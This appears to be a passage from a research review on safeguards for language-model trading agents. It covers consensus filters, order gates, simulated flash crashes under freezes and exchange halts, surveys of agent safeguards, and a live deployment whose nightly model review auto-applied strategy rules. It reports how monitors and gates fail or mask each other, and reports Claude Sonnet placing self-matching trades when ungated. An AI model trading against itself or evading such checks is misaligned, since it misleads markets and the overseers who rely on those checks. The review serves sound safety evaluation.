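On 24 October the agent reported that it still held nine Apple shares, which it had sold the day before, and it took no action. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the model's memory. But their log also includes a portfolio reconciliation that showed some leftover holdings, so the model may have read an incorrect record. A checker with the saved input could determine which explanation is right.

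### Agreement among several models

TrustTrade, the system in which Li and colleagues weight claims by how far several language models agree, first breaks each model's report into separate claims. It then calculates how similar two claims are from their wording and, if they contain numbers x and x′, from the distance between the numbers:

similarity = λ × similarity of wording + (1 − λ) × e^(−|x − x′| / σ)

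Here λ sets the relative weight of words and numbers, and σ sets how quickly a numerical difference counts against a match. Claims from different reports that are similar enough form a group, which receives the score

score = α × share of reports in the group + (1 − α) × average similarity within it

Groups with high scores go to the model that makes the trading decision, and the system gives the others less weight.

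Suppose three models report a stock's volatility as 18, 18.4 and 180, and the last is wrong. Let λ and α be 0.5 and σ be 2, and let the wording of the claims be 95% similar. The first two claims have a similarity of 0.88, and their group scores about 0.78. The wrong value matches neither of them and drops out. But if all three models read the same faulty feed and report 180, the wrong value scores 0.99, which is higher than the score for two correct but slightly different readings.

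The system can also miss differences in units, because it stores each claim's subject, value and time, among other details, but has no separate field for the unit. Two models that read 0.18 in different units may therefore seem to agree perfectly, and only the wording of their claims could reveal the difference.

Li and colleagues tested the system on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. With the filter, the average return rose from roughly 10% to 26%, while the largest fall from a peak grew from about 3% to 8%. The ratio of return to loss was almost unchanged, so there is little sign that the system earned more for the risk it took. Agreement seems to have led it to take more risk, which raised returns in that quarter.

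The filter also made the system's early decisions match its final decision more often, which Li and colleagues count as an improvement in stability. They may be right, but a system that starts with a wrong reading and never revises it would also score well on this measure.

Another problem with old market data is that a model's training data may include what happened next. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test from 1 January to 18 February 2026, in which the system made its decisions at 1 p.m. each day, using only information available by then. They report higher returns and lower risk than with the single models. This test is better evidence than the first, but it covers the same three stocks and only seven weeks.

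The models' independence is doubtful. They worked in parallel, and some came from different companies, such as OpenAI and xAI. But Li and colleagues did not measure how often the models made the same mistake, and other studies have found that models from different companies make many of the same errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress a correct claim made by only a minority of the models. In a fast market, the one model with the latest price might be in that minority.

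### When an input is missing

Feeds also fail by delivering no data. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed some of the information given to agents that traded options on market data from 2025, and compared each run with a normal run on the same case. The tests used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 24 cases for each type of removal in each short-term task.

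One test withheld information from agents trading options that expire the same day. The agents normally see price data at several time scales and the "Greeks", which measure how an option's price responds to the stock price, volatility and the passing of time. When both were missing, DeepSeek made no trades in 23 of 24 sessions (95.8%), although it had traded in every normal session. Qwen made no trades in 45.8% of sessions, while GPT-OSS traded in all of them.

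DeepSeek's response looks like that of a checker that fails closed, but nobody designed it that way, and it behaved differently when other inputs were missing. In trades around company earnings reports, Luo and colleagues removed implied volatility, which is central to judging whether an option is expensive. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS still traded in every case, and their returns fell by an average of 4.2 and 5.8 percentage points, respectively. Neither fall is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but both are large enough to worry about. A coded rule that required implied volatility before any options order would have blocked such orders from all three models when it was missing.

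Removing the agents' view of their own account had a more consistent effect. In the same-day options test, the largest fall from a peak averaged 12.4%, up from 4.4%, and it increased for all three models. The agents also traded less, completing 16 orders per session instead of 29.5. The average return rose by 2.4 points, which on its own would suggest that removing the information helped, but the rise came from large gains in a few sessions, and the median change was negative for every model.

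A missing news feed would have been even harder to detect from trading activity. Around earnings reports, the agents completed 7.3 orders per case without news and 7.1 with it. A checker therefore has to test whether the news arrived.

Luo and colleagues also replayed recorded trades through a simple coded guard that stops an agent from closing the same position twice, which would turn a holding into a short position or the reverse. Across eight models, the guard intervened in 93 of 816 same-day sessions. Qwen accounted for 43 of these, and GPT-5.6 Terra for none. In Qwen's worst session, the guard reduced the loss from 7.4% to 4.6%.

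For most models the guard hardly changed returns, and GPT-OSS did very slightly worse with it, presumably because some of its accidental positions had made money. The guard still serves a purpose, since it enforces what the agent intended. But the replay kept all later decisions fixed, so it can't show how an agent would respond to a rejected order. The agent might drop the order or send a different one that the guard doesn't cover.

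### Why returns are a poor measure

An agent's monthly return varies a good deal even when the agent has no faults. The adaptive agent in *TradeTrap* had a yearly volatility of 13.7% without tampering, or about 4% a month. Its return fell by 5.9 percentage points when Yan and colleagues falsified its record of past trades. Both runs used the same market prices, which removes some of the chance variation, but with only one return for each condition, it is hard to say how much of the fall the false record caused. A loss of 61% is too large for chance variation of this size to explain.

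Trading costs can also change the result. *TradeTrap* charged no fees and assumed that every order traded at the recorded price, so the agent that made 391 trades had no trading costs. In *LiveOption*, three of the eight models earned slightly positive average returns on same-day options. When Luo and colleagues included a realistic gap between buying and selling prices, all three gains disappeared.

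Recorded prices also don't respond to the agent. In a backtest, an agent can sell its whole position without pushing the price down, and so could a thousand copies of it. This is why *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* then puts its headline results into a simulated market. Without a price response, a backtest may make a mistaken sale look cheaper than it is, and it can't show whether a halt protects other traders.

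None of these experiments can show how often the errors occur in practice, because the researchers chose the errors. A model that sold on every fake headline in a test might receive one a year or one a day in real trading.

### Measuring a second model as a checker

No published experiment seems to measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of a second model that checks a trading agent's reading of market data. The closest results come from other financial tasks.

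*FormaFin* (2026) tests a checker on questions about debt clauses, such as how much borrowing capacity is left. A small language model turns each clause into a formula, and the checker compares the formula's result with another model's answer. It flags every answer that doesn't match and every question the formula can't handle. It caught between 98.0% and 99.7% of the errors made by open models, some of them ten times the size of the small model, and 95.6% of those made by a leading commercial model. It wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers.

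These are impressive figures, but trading is a harder setting because errors should be much rarer. One of the models in the test answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, so most alarms about it were bound to be right. Suppose instead that the checker keeps the rates it had with the commercial model, but faces the 10 misreadings in 10,000 decisions of the earlier example:

True alarms: 10 × 0.956 ≈ 9.6

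False alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. That is below the 3.8% needed to justify a halt in that example, so this checker would not be accurate enough to stop trading by itself.

*FormaFin* also reduced false flags by requiring two separately produced formulas to provably agree. On the 89% of questions that met this condition, false flags fell to at most 0.8%, and the checker still caught at least 94.4% of errors. In the trading example, this would raise the share of alarms that are correct to about 11%. The 11% of questions without provable agreement are probably harder and would need some other treatment.

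Much of the strength of the checker in *FormaFin* comes from the formula, which distinguishes it from a model that simply gives a second opinion. *FinVerify* (2026), which proposes a framework for checking financial agents, makes a similar distinction. A model's criticism of its own work depends on the model under test, while a second model acting as a judge gives a verdict but no list of failed checks that code could verify.

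The examples in *FinVerify* resemble the misreadings that a trading checker has to find. In one, an agent compared Walmart's fiscal 2025 figure with Tesla's for 2024. In another, it correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but then reported an increase of $6 million. Code can catch both errors if the agent has to state the year and the sign in separate fields. A second model reading the finished text might catch them too, or it might accept the reported increase.

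A direct test for trading wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could take a few thousand real market messages, plant known errors in some, and have an agent read them. The checker would then see the messages and the agent's readings without knowing which were wrong. The test should also include mistakes the agent makes by itself, since a checker built on a similar model is most likely to share those.

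Estimating a checker's error rates takes many test cases. If a checker raises no false alarms on n correct readings, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 correct readings with no false alarms. Showing that the checker misses fewer than 5% of errors takes about 60 planted errors, all caught. The planted errors need to be of different kinds, because a checker that catches one missing decimal point will probably catch the others.

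## Simulated markets with and without automatic halts

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* shows what happens when hundreds of agents sell at once by simulating a market where every sale lowers the price. The agents buy and sell with the same probabilities as the three language models in the headline tests, so most of them sell everything after bad news.

### How orders move the price

The market trades one stock for an hour. The stock is worth $100 throughout, so any lower price is a mistake. Each second, the simulation computes

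price change = impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of one cent. The impact starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold after a volatile minute. Wang and Saxena modelled this on the US flash crash of 2010, when buyers became scarcer as volatility rose, and prices fell about 9% before recovering within the hour.

Value traders push the price back towards $100. For every dollar below $100, they buy 80 shares a second. If someone sells at a steady rate, the price drops until the value traders are buying just as fast:

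fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore lower the price by $2.50, and it falls 2.6% in the simulation. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower it by $9.17, and it falls 9.2% in the simulation.

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the median decision time of the TradingAgents framework. The agents start their cycles at different moments, and an agent that sells does so in one order for its whole position. If 400 agents read a fake headline and sell, about 112,000 shares reach the market within four minutes. The formula predicts a fall of $5.80, but the deepest fall averages 9.6%.

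The difference probably arises because several whole positions can reach the market within a few seconds, after earlier sales have already raised the impact. Results from deeper markets support this explanation. With 200 agents, the headline causes a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs. In markets two to ten times deeper, with proportionally more agents, that share drops to between 0% and 24%, because orders from a larger population arrive more evenly.

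### What each control stops

The simulation applies three shocks, each starting at minute ten. One is a fake headline about an SEC investigation. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents and by itself lowers the price by only 0.1%. The other two are the large sales described above, which involve no false information. The smaller sale tests whether agents turn a modest fall into a crash, and the larger one tests whether they deepen a crash that others started.

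Wang and Saxena then add three controls, separately and together. The main one is a freeze, which stops the agents from placing new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of a normal 60-second change. No language model is involved in the decision. The second is a set of loss limits, which cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third is confirmation, which lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source reports the same news.

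The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that decide like DeepSeek, the model most inclined to sell when prices drop.

| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
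| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Prices fell less after the two sales with Gemini agents (4.6% and 10.8%) than with DeepSeek agents, because the Gemini agents bought part of the dip. Luna agents ignored price changes and did not make either fall worse. All three models did about equally badly after the headline.

Confirmation completely stops the headline crash but has no effect on the other two shocks, in which agents react to real prices. The loss limits keep agents from selling into a falling market, but an agent that reads the headline sells before it has lost anything. With these limits alone, 6% of headline runs still end in a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%.

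The freeze is effective against all three shocks, but it can't start until the first few sales after the headline have pushed the price down. It also doesn't reduce the direct impact of the larger sale, because the outside seller isn't subject to the freeze.

The design partly determines these results. A frozen agent has the same effect on the price as an absent one, so freezing the agents early enough was bound to return the market's figures to those without agents. The experiment shows that a simple price rule can react early enough, which wasn't guaranteed because orders were already on their way. It provides much less evidence about whether a freeze is harmless for someone who needs to trade.

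### When confirmation fails for some agents

Confirmation can fail for some agents, for example if their second source has copied the first. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of headline runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800 agents, the crash rate was 80% to 100%, depending on the model.

Both cases leave about 200 agents acting on the fake headline, and 200 agents without any controls crash the market in about 92% of runs. The agents that check their sources properly don't offset the others. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the crash rate is 2%, so in a population of 800, confirmation would have to work for about seven in eight agents to make a crash unlikely.

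A firm can make its own agents confirm the news but not other firms' agents, so the freeze and the loss limits are a useful second safeguard. With both in place, no run crashed, even when confirmation failed for half of the agents.

### False halts in calm hours

The freeze also starts when nothing is wrong. The table gives the average number of halts per hour in a market with 400 agents and no shock.

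| Agents | Limit of three standard deviations | Limit of five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Luna agents don't trade in a calm hour, so they have nothing to halt.

Gemini agents are halted 2.4 times per calm hour, for ten minutes each time, which blocks their new orders for 24 minutes of the hour. At that rate, a full US trading day would include more than 15 halts and over two and a half hours without new orders. DeepSeek agents would be unable to place new orders for about 40 minutes a day.

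The agents set off these halts themselves, and a rough calculation from the simulation's settings shows how easily. With only noise and value traders, the standard deviation of a 60-second price change is about 5 cents, so the freeze starts after a fall of about 16 cents. One agent selling 300 shares lowers the price by 300 × $0.0004 = 12 cents. Two such sales within a few seconds are enough to halt all 400 agents, even though both sellers may have had sensible reasons to sell. Gemini agents cause more halts because they trade more, buying after small dips and sometimes selling later.

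The checker flags the agents' normal activity as abnormal because its limit was based on a "calm" market, meaning one in which the agents were not trading. An operator could instead base the limit on price changes measured while the agents are running. That should reduce false halts, but if the agents were already behaving badly during the measurement, the checker would classify that behaviour as normal.

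Raising the limit to five standard deviations reduces protection surprisingly little. With the loss limits also in place, the deepest fall stays within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents for every shock. The higher limit cuts false halts by two-thirds for DeepSeek agents. It cuts them by less for Gemini agents, and their rate of 1.5 an hour is still high.

Besides halting trading, the freeze and the loss limits together reduce how much Gemini agents trade in calm periods, from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. The position cap of 300 shares contributes to this because every agent starts with 300 shares and so can't buy more. Raising the cap to 600 brought trading back to 9.8% and changed the falls under the loss limits by at most 0.1 points, so the lower cap restricted trading with little or no benefit.

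### Freezing an agent or selling its position

When an agent has lost 3%, a checker can stop it from trading or sell what it holds. In the simulated market, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs when agents sold automatically at that point, although selling is a standard way for a single investor to limit losses.

The first agents to reach the limit sell, their sales lower the price, and the lower price pushes other agents over the limit. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) describes this loop with a short equation:

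p = p₀ − c × Φ(d)

Here p is the logarithm of the price, p₀ is what p would be without forced sales, and c measures how far those sales can push it down. Φ(d) is the share of automatic sell orders that have been triggered once the price has dropped by d. A larger drop triggers more orders, which deepen the drop. A short, sharp shock such as a false report can start this loop even if the stock's value hasn't changed.

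Wang and Saxena's agents all have the same 3% limit, which is close to the worst case. Φ jumps from almost zero to almost one around a single price, so nearly everyone sells together. If 400 agents sold 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would fall by $48 even at the lowest impact. If the limits ranged from, say, 3% to 20%, the value traders would have more time to buy between groups of sales. The figure of 400 in 450 therefore shows what can happen when many people copy the same setting, but would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary stop-loss orders cause a collapse.

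The freeze didn't help against these sales because they bypassed it. The larger outside sale ended in a collapse in all 150 runs that combined automatic selling with the freeze. Many designs deliberately let risk-reducing orders through during a halt. This result is a serious argument against doing so without a limit, because a sale can reduce one account's risk and still make the market more dangerous for all the others. An hourly limit on such sales might help, but the simulation didn't test one.

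A frozen agent can't react to bad news that is true. Wang and Saxena tested this case by lowering the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

Wang and Saxena conclude that a halt doesn't trap investors in a falling stock. This holds in their simulated market, where the agents' own selling deepens the fall and value traders always bring the price back. But a single frozen agent would be worse off if many others could still sell, because they would get out first. Borrowing would also change the result, because an owner who had borrowed to hold several times the value of the account, as Claude did in its bitcoin trade, could lose everything while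 waiting for the price to recover.

### Why the exchange pause never started

The simulation also includes a version of Limit Up-Limit Down. The price can't move more than 5% from its average over the last five minutes, and if it stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, or in 1,500 runs with the four real hoaxes.

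The band follows the price down. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower edge of the band is 5% below that:

$96.80 × 0.95 = $91.96

The price has dropped 8% but is still four cents inside the band. If it had dropped to $92 in 20 seconds, the average would still have been near $100 and the price would have hit the edge of the band at about $95. Because the agents decide slowly, their sales are spread over four minutes, just slow enough to avoid the pause. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%.

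An older simulation found the same weakness with different traders. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated 1,000 traders and a long series of mistaken sell orders. They found that a moving band prevents a deep fall only if

width of the band / length of its time window < speed of the fall

In the simulated market, the price fell by about 5.2% of the stock's value per 10,000 time steps. With a 10,000-step window, a 1% band reduced the total fall from 20.5% to about 3%. A 10% band made no difference because the price never moved that far within one window.

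Mizuta and Yagi compare the current price with a single earlier price, while Limit Up-Limit Down compares it with a five-minute average. In a steady fall, that average lags the price by about two and a half minutes, so a 5% band halts trading only if the price falls faster than about 2% a minute. The price in the main simulated crash, with 400 agents, falls at close to that rate.

The pause did start during the larger outside sale, about twice per run. It reduced the deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, compared with 9.2% without agents. It can't do more because the agents' orders wait during the pause and reach the market afterwards. In Mizuta and Yagi's model, the period of mistaken orders keeps running while trading is stopped, so some of those orders never arrive and a pause looks much better. Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusions to mistaken orders in single stocks.

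### How far the simulated market can be trusted

The exact number of agents needed for a crash means little outside this simulation. The 400 agents together hold stock worth $12 million, and selling that much over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded stock. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 did so in 97%. Separate cycles are probably more realistic than the main setting, because real agents don't share a clock.

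The general mechanism looks more robust. With live calls to Luna, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as with its recorded probabilities. Faster models made the crash worse. With DeepSeek agents that decided every 60 seconds, the fall after the larger sale deepened to 35.9% because they sold sooner. Across 15 variations of the market and the agents, the freeze and loss limits kept every fall within 1.1 points of the fall without agents.

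The simulation's most important assumption is that the value traders never run out of money and always know that the stock is worth $100. With half as many value traders, the larger sale lowers the price by 18.4% even without any agents. In a real crash, potential buyers often can't tell whether a fall is a mistake, and some of them stop buying.

Other simulators assume harsher market conditions. In *CrashGym*, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a shock can have a lasting effect on the price. The market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell, can cut its orders to a quarter of their normal size under stress. Another trader has borrowed money and must sell when its own capital falls below a set share of its position, between 3% and 7%. Each forced sale lowers the price and can cause another. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash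 Simulation* (2026) found that, in 500 simulated runs, reducing borrowing prevented crashes much more effectively than reducing the pressure to sell.

Neither simulator was used to test the freeze. It would probably help less in markets like these, because freezing an agent's orders doesn't stop a lender from selling the agent's position. Wang and Saxena's agents don't borrow, so this failure can't occur in their market.

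### What order gates cost language-model traders

A gate can also be expensive for an agent that trades properly. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions. In half of them, the model had to buy 40 lots of a stock (a lot is a fixed number of shares), and in the other half it acted as a market maker.

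The strictest gate in these sessions rejected any order that

- was more than twice as large as the usual quantity on offer at the best price, or brought the model's total waiting orders on one side above that size
- added a third price level on one side
- would have traded with one of the model's own waiting orders
- came after the model had cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 recent orders.

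A separate alarm checked each session afterward for suspicious trading patterns. It flagged only self-matches, trades in which the model bought from itself. Without a gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. With a gate, neither model did it.

The gate reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Very little of this reduction came from stopping self-matches, which accounted for 16 of the 89 rejections. The limit on price levels accounted for 63, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices. Haiku's market making didn't get worse, but it completed about 5 percentage points less of its purchases under the gate.

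The conduct reminder reduced Sonnet's alarms without a clear loss of trading. It reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots a session, roughly a fifth, with no detectable benefit, because Haiku had hardly any self-matches to prevent.

The absence of alarms shows very little about the models. The alarm counts self-matches, which the gate rejects, so the count had to be zero whatever orders the models sent. Sonnet still sent 16 orders that would have caused a self-match. Evaluations of whether an agent has improved should therefore count rejected orders as well as alarms.

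Nandi and colleagues show that the same thing can happen less obviously when a gate and an alarm use different numbers. Suppose the gate keeps a trader's waiting orders below twice the usual quantity, and the alarm goes off at three times the usual quantity. Accepted orders can only shrink, as they trade or the trader cancels them, so the total never reaches the alarm's limit. A firm that tests its alarm with the gate on therefore can't learn whether the alarm works.

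Short tests can also greatly understate how much legitimate trading a gate prevents. Nandi and colleagues ran a simple scripted market maker that replaces its quotes often, as many legitimate market makers do. In 12-minute sessions, the gate reduced its trading by about 14%. In one-hour sessions, the reduction was 75%, because the rule against frequent cancellations kept shutting it out. The sessions with Haiku and Sonnet lasted only 12 minutes, so the gate's effect on them might also grow over a full day.

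False alarms also depended heavily on timing. One alarm rule applied only to orders that the trader cancelled within 180 seconds. A legitimate market maker that replaced its quotes every 170 seconds triggered the alarm in 39 of 40 sessions, while one that replaced them every 190 seconds never triggered it.

*TradeGauntlet* is a narrow test with one stock, one trader, and background orders that refill every second, so it can't show how a gate works in a panic. Both models come from Anthropic, and Nandi and colleagues dropped 7% to 8% of the sessions because a reply was unreadable. The gates check only the orders, so the cost figures don't cover a checker that tests whether the agent read its signals correctly. Wang and Saxena's confirmation rule is the closest to such a checker in either simulator, but their test with true news covered only the freeze and the loss limits, so the cost of waiting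 for confirmation is unknown. If the second report arrives minutes after the first, an agent that waits for it may have to sell at a lower price.

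## Surveys of existing trading agents and records from live use

Most of the trading agents in two surveys by Wang and Saxena lack the hard limits that prevented crashes in the simulated market, and very few check the information they read. Wang and Saxena also ran the headline tests and that simulation. Records from two live deployments show some of the errors that get through in practice.

### How the surveys chose and rated agents

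Wang and Saxena searched broker documentation, research papers and GitHub for their October 2026 survey of options agents. Six GitHub searches returned 765 projects, of which 215 were options agents that use a language model. Developers created 198 of those 215 in 2026, including 129 in the two weeks around one online contest whose rules required options trading.

The survey rates 26 systems in depth, 22 of which can place orders. Eight are brokers' own interfaces, through which a customer's language model can read the account and place orders. Two are academic systems, and seven are public projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The survey includes every system of these three kinds that its search found. Wang and Saxena then picked nine less popular projects to cover other designs, such as a model that can veto trades but not start them.

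The ratings cover 18 safeguards. A safeguard earns full credit only if something outside the model enforces it, such as code or the broker's policy. It earns partial credit if it is optional, can be cleared by the agent, or is only an instruction to the model. An instruction is weak protection against misread data. Suppose the prompt limits daily risk to 1% of the account, and the model reads a volatility of 18% as 0.18%. It will use the wrong volatility to apply the limit and report that it has complied.

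The September survey, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, covers academic designs for trading stocks and other assets. It includes the 15 of 127 candidate papers that describe an agent making its own trading decisions in enough detail to rate. Two people rated each design on four aspects of robustness (noticing trouble early, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering) and five aspects of security.

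### Limits on orders

Ten of the 22 options agents that can place orders enforce a limit outside the model. Such limits are probably less common overall, because most of the ten come from the group that Wang and Saxena picked by hand.

| Group | Can place orders | Enforce a limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 3 |
| Public projects with at least 20 stars | 7 | 1 |
| Less popular projects, picked for their design | 7 | 6 |

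In the first two groups, only 4 of 15 systems have such a limit, or about 27%.

The category also includes mandatory human approval, which its name does not suggest. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation get full credit because the customer must approve every order. This approval is a real check, but the customer may not notice that an order is faulty. For example, if an agent has dropped the protective half of an options trade, the order on the screen looks like a routine sale that brings in money.

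A limit on order size doesn't necessarily limit the loss. Suppose an agent limited to one contract, which covers 100 shares, sells a call (an option to buy) with a strike of $100 and no offsetting position. If the stock rises to $300, the agent loses $20,000 minus the price it received for the option. At $500, it loses $40,000 minus that price. Thirteen of the 26 systems can incur unlimited losses this way, including four that have a limit outside the model. Only four of the 22 that can trade compute the largest possible loss and enforce a cap on it.

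A broker can remove this danger for every agent that trades through it. Alpaca, named in 136 of the 215 GitHub projects, rejects unprotected option sales from all customers. An agent there can still lose a lot, because selling a put may oblige it to buy a stock at the agreed price after the stock has fallen.

Five of the 22 systems enforce monitoring with a kill switch. Seventeen can trade without a person approving each order, so at least 12 can do so with no enforced kill switch. RTS 6 requires every EU investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch. In the US, an agent's orders still pass through its broker's checks under Rule 15c3-5, but those mainly cap order size and credit, which doesn't limit how much an option seller can lose.

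The academic designs do worse. None of the 15 earns full credit for any aspect of robustness, and they get no credit in 39 of the 60 robustness ratings. Six designs get partial credit for containing losses. One of them, ContestTrade, lowers an agent's ranking only after the agent has lost money.

### Checks on what the agent reads

None of the 26 options systems compares its market data with an independent source, and none verifies where its news and other text come from. Eight have a partial safeguard for text, which Wang and Saxena describe as an instruction to the model. Three systems get figures such as implied volatility from a pricing model or an authoritative source and run sanity checks on the result.

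None of the surveyed systems fully enforces a response to volatility spikes, price gaps, trading halts or stale data. If the VIX feed froze, as the VIX futures index did in February 2018, these designs would not reliably stop the agent from trading on the old value.

One of the two best-protected systems, alpaca-options-agent, was an entry in the online contest and had no stars. Code examines each possible trade first, and the language model can only decline trades that the code has approved. The system sends both halves of a two-option trade as a single order, so it can't end up holding only the dangerous half. It enforces eight safeguards outside the model, more than any broker interface, but nothing checks whether the option prices are right. If the feed is wrong, the code and the model will both use the same wrong prices.

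The other system with eight safeguards had three stars. The popular platform lumibot had 2,086 stars and enforced none of the 18 safeguards outside the model. Counting systems therefore probably overstates how well protected a typical user is.

The academic designs do little to detect anomalous signals. Five of the 15 get partial credit for noticing trouble early, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no automatic alert on the VIX or any similar measure. FinMem, for example, trades more cautiously after it has already lost money. Eight designs get partial credit for handling doubtful information. Six of these get it for combining inputs or opinions, for example by voting or debate, which helps little when every model has read the same false report.

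### Controls that exist only on paper

QuantAgent's paper describes a separate agent that monitors risk, but the code its developers released doesn't include one. QuantAgent was one of only three designs with partial credit for all four aspects of robustness, and that rating depends partly on the missing agent.

Seven of the 15 academic designs have released code, and four of those releases lack a component that the paper or documentation describes. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. This is less alarming because none includes code for sending orders to a broker, but it becomes dangerous if someone connects the software to a real account and assumes that it includes the paper's risk controls.

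The code isn't consistently worse than the papers describe, though. Ratings based on the code match those based on the paper in 39 of 63 cases, and are better in 21 and worse in three. In ten of those 21, the code rates better because it can't send orders and so can't misuse them. The language model that audited the code was also given the paper ratings, which may have biased its own ratings towards them.

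Several options agents have safeguards that are weaker in operation than their feature lists suggest. Webull's interface contains limits on order size and value, but neither of the functions that check option orders uses them. In schwab-mcp, which connects a model to a Charles Schwab account, a documented setting turns off human approval. tasty-agent's only confirmation step is a sentence in the model's instructions, and its order tool trades after a single call.

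A builder could find such faults by sending a forbidden order on a paper-trading account and checking whether anything rejects it. Only four of the 26 systems have even partial documented testing against deliberate attacks.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are based on public documents rather than running systems, so a broker's undocumented safeguard counts as missing, and a documented safeguard that an operator has switched off counts as present. Documents can also conflict. Robinhood's support article describes an agent that only buys options, while the description of its order tool also allows some kinds of selling. Neither survey covers trading firms' private systems, which may well have better controls.

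Few people rated the systems. In the options survey, one person rated the first systems, and a language model helped to rate the 13 that Wang and Saxena added later. Nobody measured how closely a second person would have agreed. This is a concern because a language model that applied the criteria of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* to the academic designs disagreed with the human ratings 53% of the time. The model may have rated poorly, or the criteria may leave a lot of room for judgement.

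The exact counts could therefore shift by a few systems. The finding that none of the 26 cross-checks its market data seems more reliable than most, since a developer who had built such a check would have good reason to mention it. But the surveys record which safeguards are missing, not whether their absence caused harm. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent.

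### AllPath's layers of checks

Zhang ran AllPath's agent on a paper account and recorded every change it proposed to its own strategies from 11 August to 2 October 2026. The automatic gates rejected none of these changes.

AllPath has three layers of checks. The first is plain code, which compares prices with the trading rules every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours and applies limits to every order. The second is a language model that reviews the day's trading each night in at most 12 steps. It can propose changes to the strategies but can't place orders. The third is the operator, who sees each proposal next to the current version of the strategy.

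For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change from the nightly review. After that, those changes took effect automatically if they passed the gates. Changes the agent proposed in chat with the operator always needed approval.

| Source of the proposal | Proposals | Applied | Rejected by the operator | Replaced by a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, with approval | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
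| Nightly review, automatic | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, with approval | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 119 | 113 | 3 | 3 |

The lack of rejections by the gates is weak evidence that the changes were good. The gates compare file versions and check that a proposal alters only the trading rules and the reasoning behind them, so a terrible rule can pass. The operator rejected two nightly proposals that had passed the gates, because he thought semiconductor stocks were cyclical.

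During the automatic period, the nightly review added 19 rules without prior approval, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. In one case, the review added the same exit rule to four strategies on 31 August, and the operator removed all four copies on 8 September. Zhang points out that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, because the operator may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. Still, any removed rules that were mistakes could have affected trading for about a week.

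Approval in advance was also slow. The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the six early proposals, and one waited more than three days over a weekend. Such delays hardly matter for a change to a long-term strategy, but they matter more for orders, where approval took roughly 20 minutes to two hours on some volatile stocks. On 21 September, a rule to sell one stock above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038 because the price had fallen in the meantime.

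The agent noticed this pattern and saved a lesson in its memory to treat trigger prices as accurate to within about 1%, and not to take a trade inside that range as a sign of a faulty rule. This is sensible, but it could also lead the nightly review to dismiss a real fault of the same size.

### What AllPath's checks caught and missed

Zhang lists 20 faults from building and running the system, six of which appeared in live operation. An independent reviewer, who tried to break each change before it went live, found 13 others, including one that could have executed the same order twice. The remaining entry is a design decision that closed a loophole. The table shows the faults most relevant to checkers.

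| Fault | What found or contained it |
|---|---|
| Four strategies went unmonitored for days | The operator |
| The system recorded option orders as submitted although the broker's reply had no order number | The operator, reading the journal |
| The price feed delivered a value that wasn't finite | Code |
| A model's market analysis was unreadable | Code, which passed the case to the operator |
| A position limit was in percent while the weights were decimals | The agent's nightly review |
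| A missing program prevented option sales for 2.5 hours | Code, which logged the errors and kept retrying |

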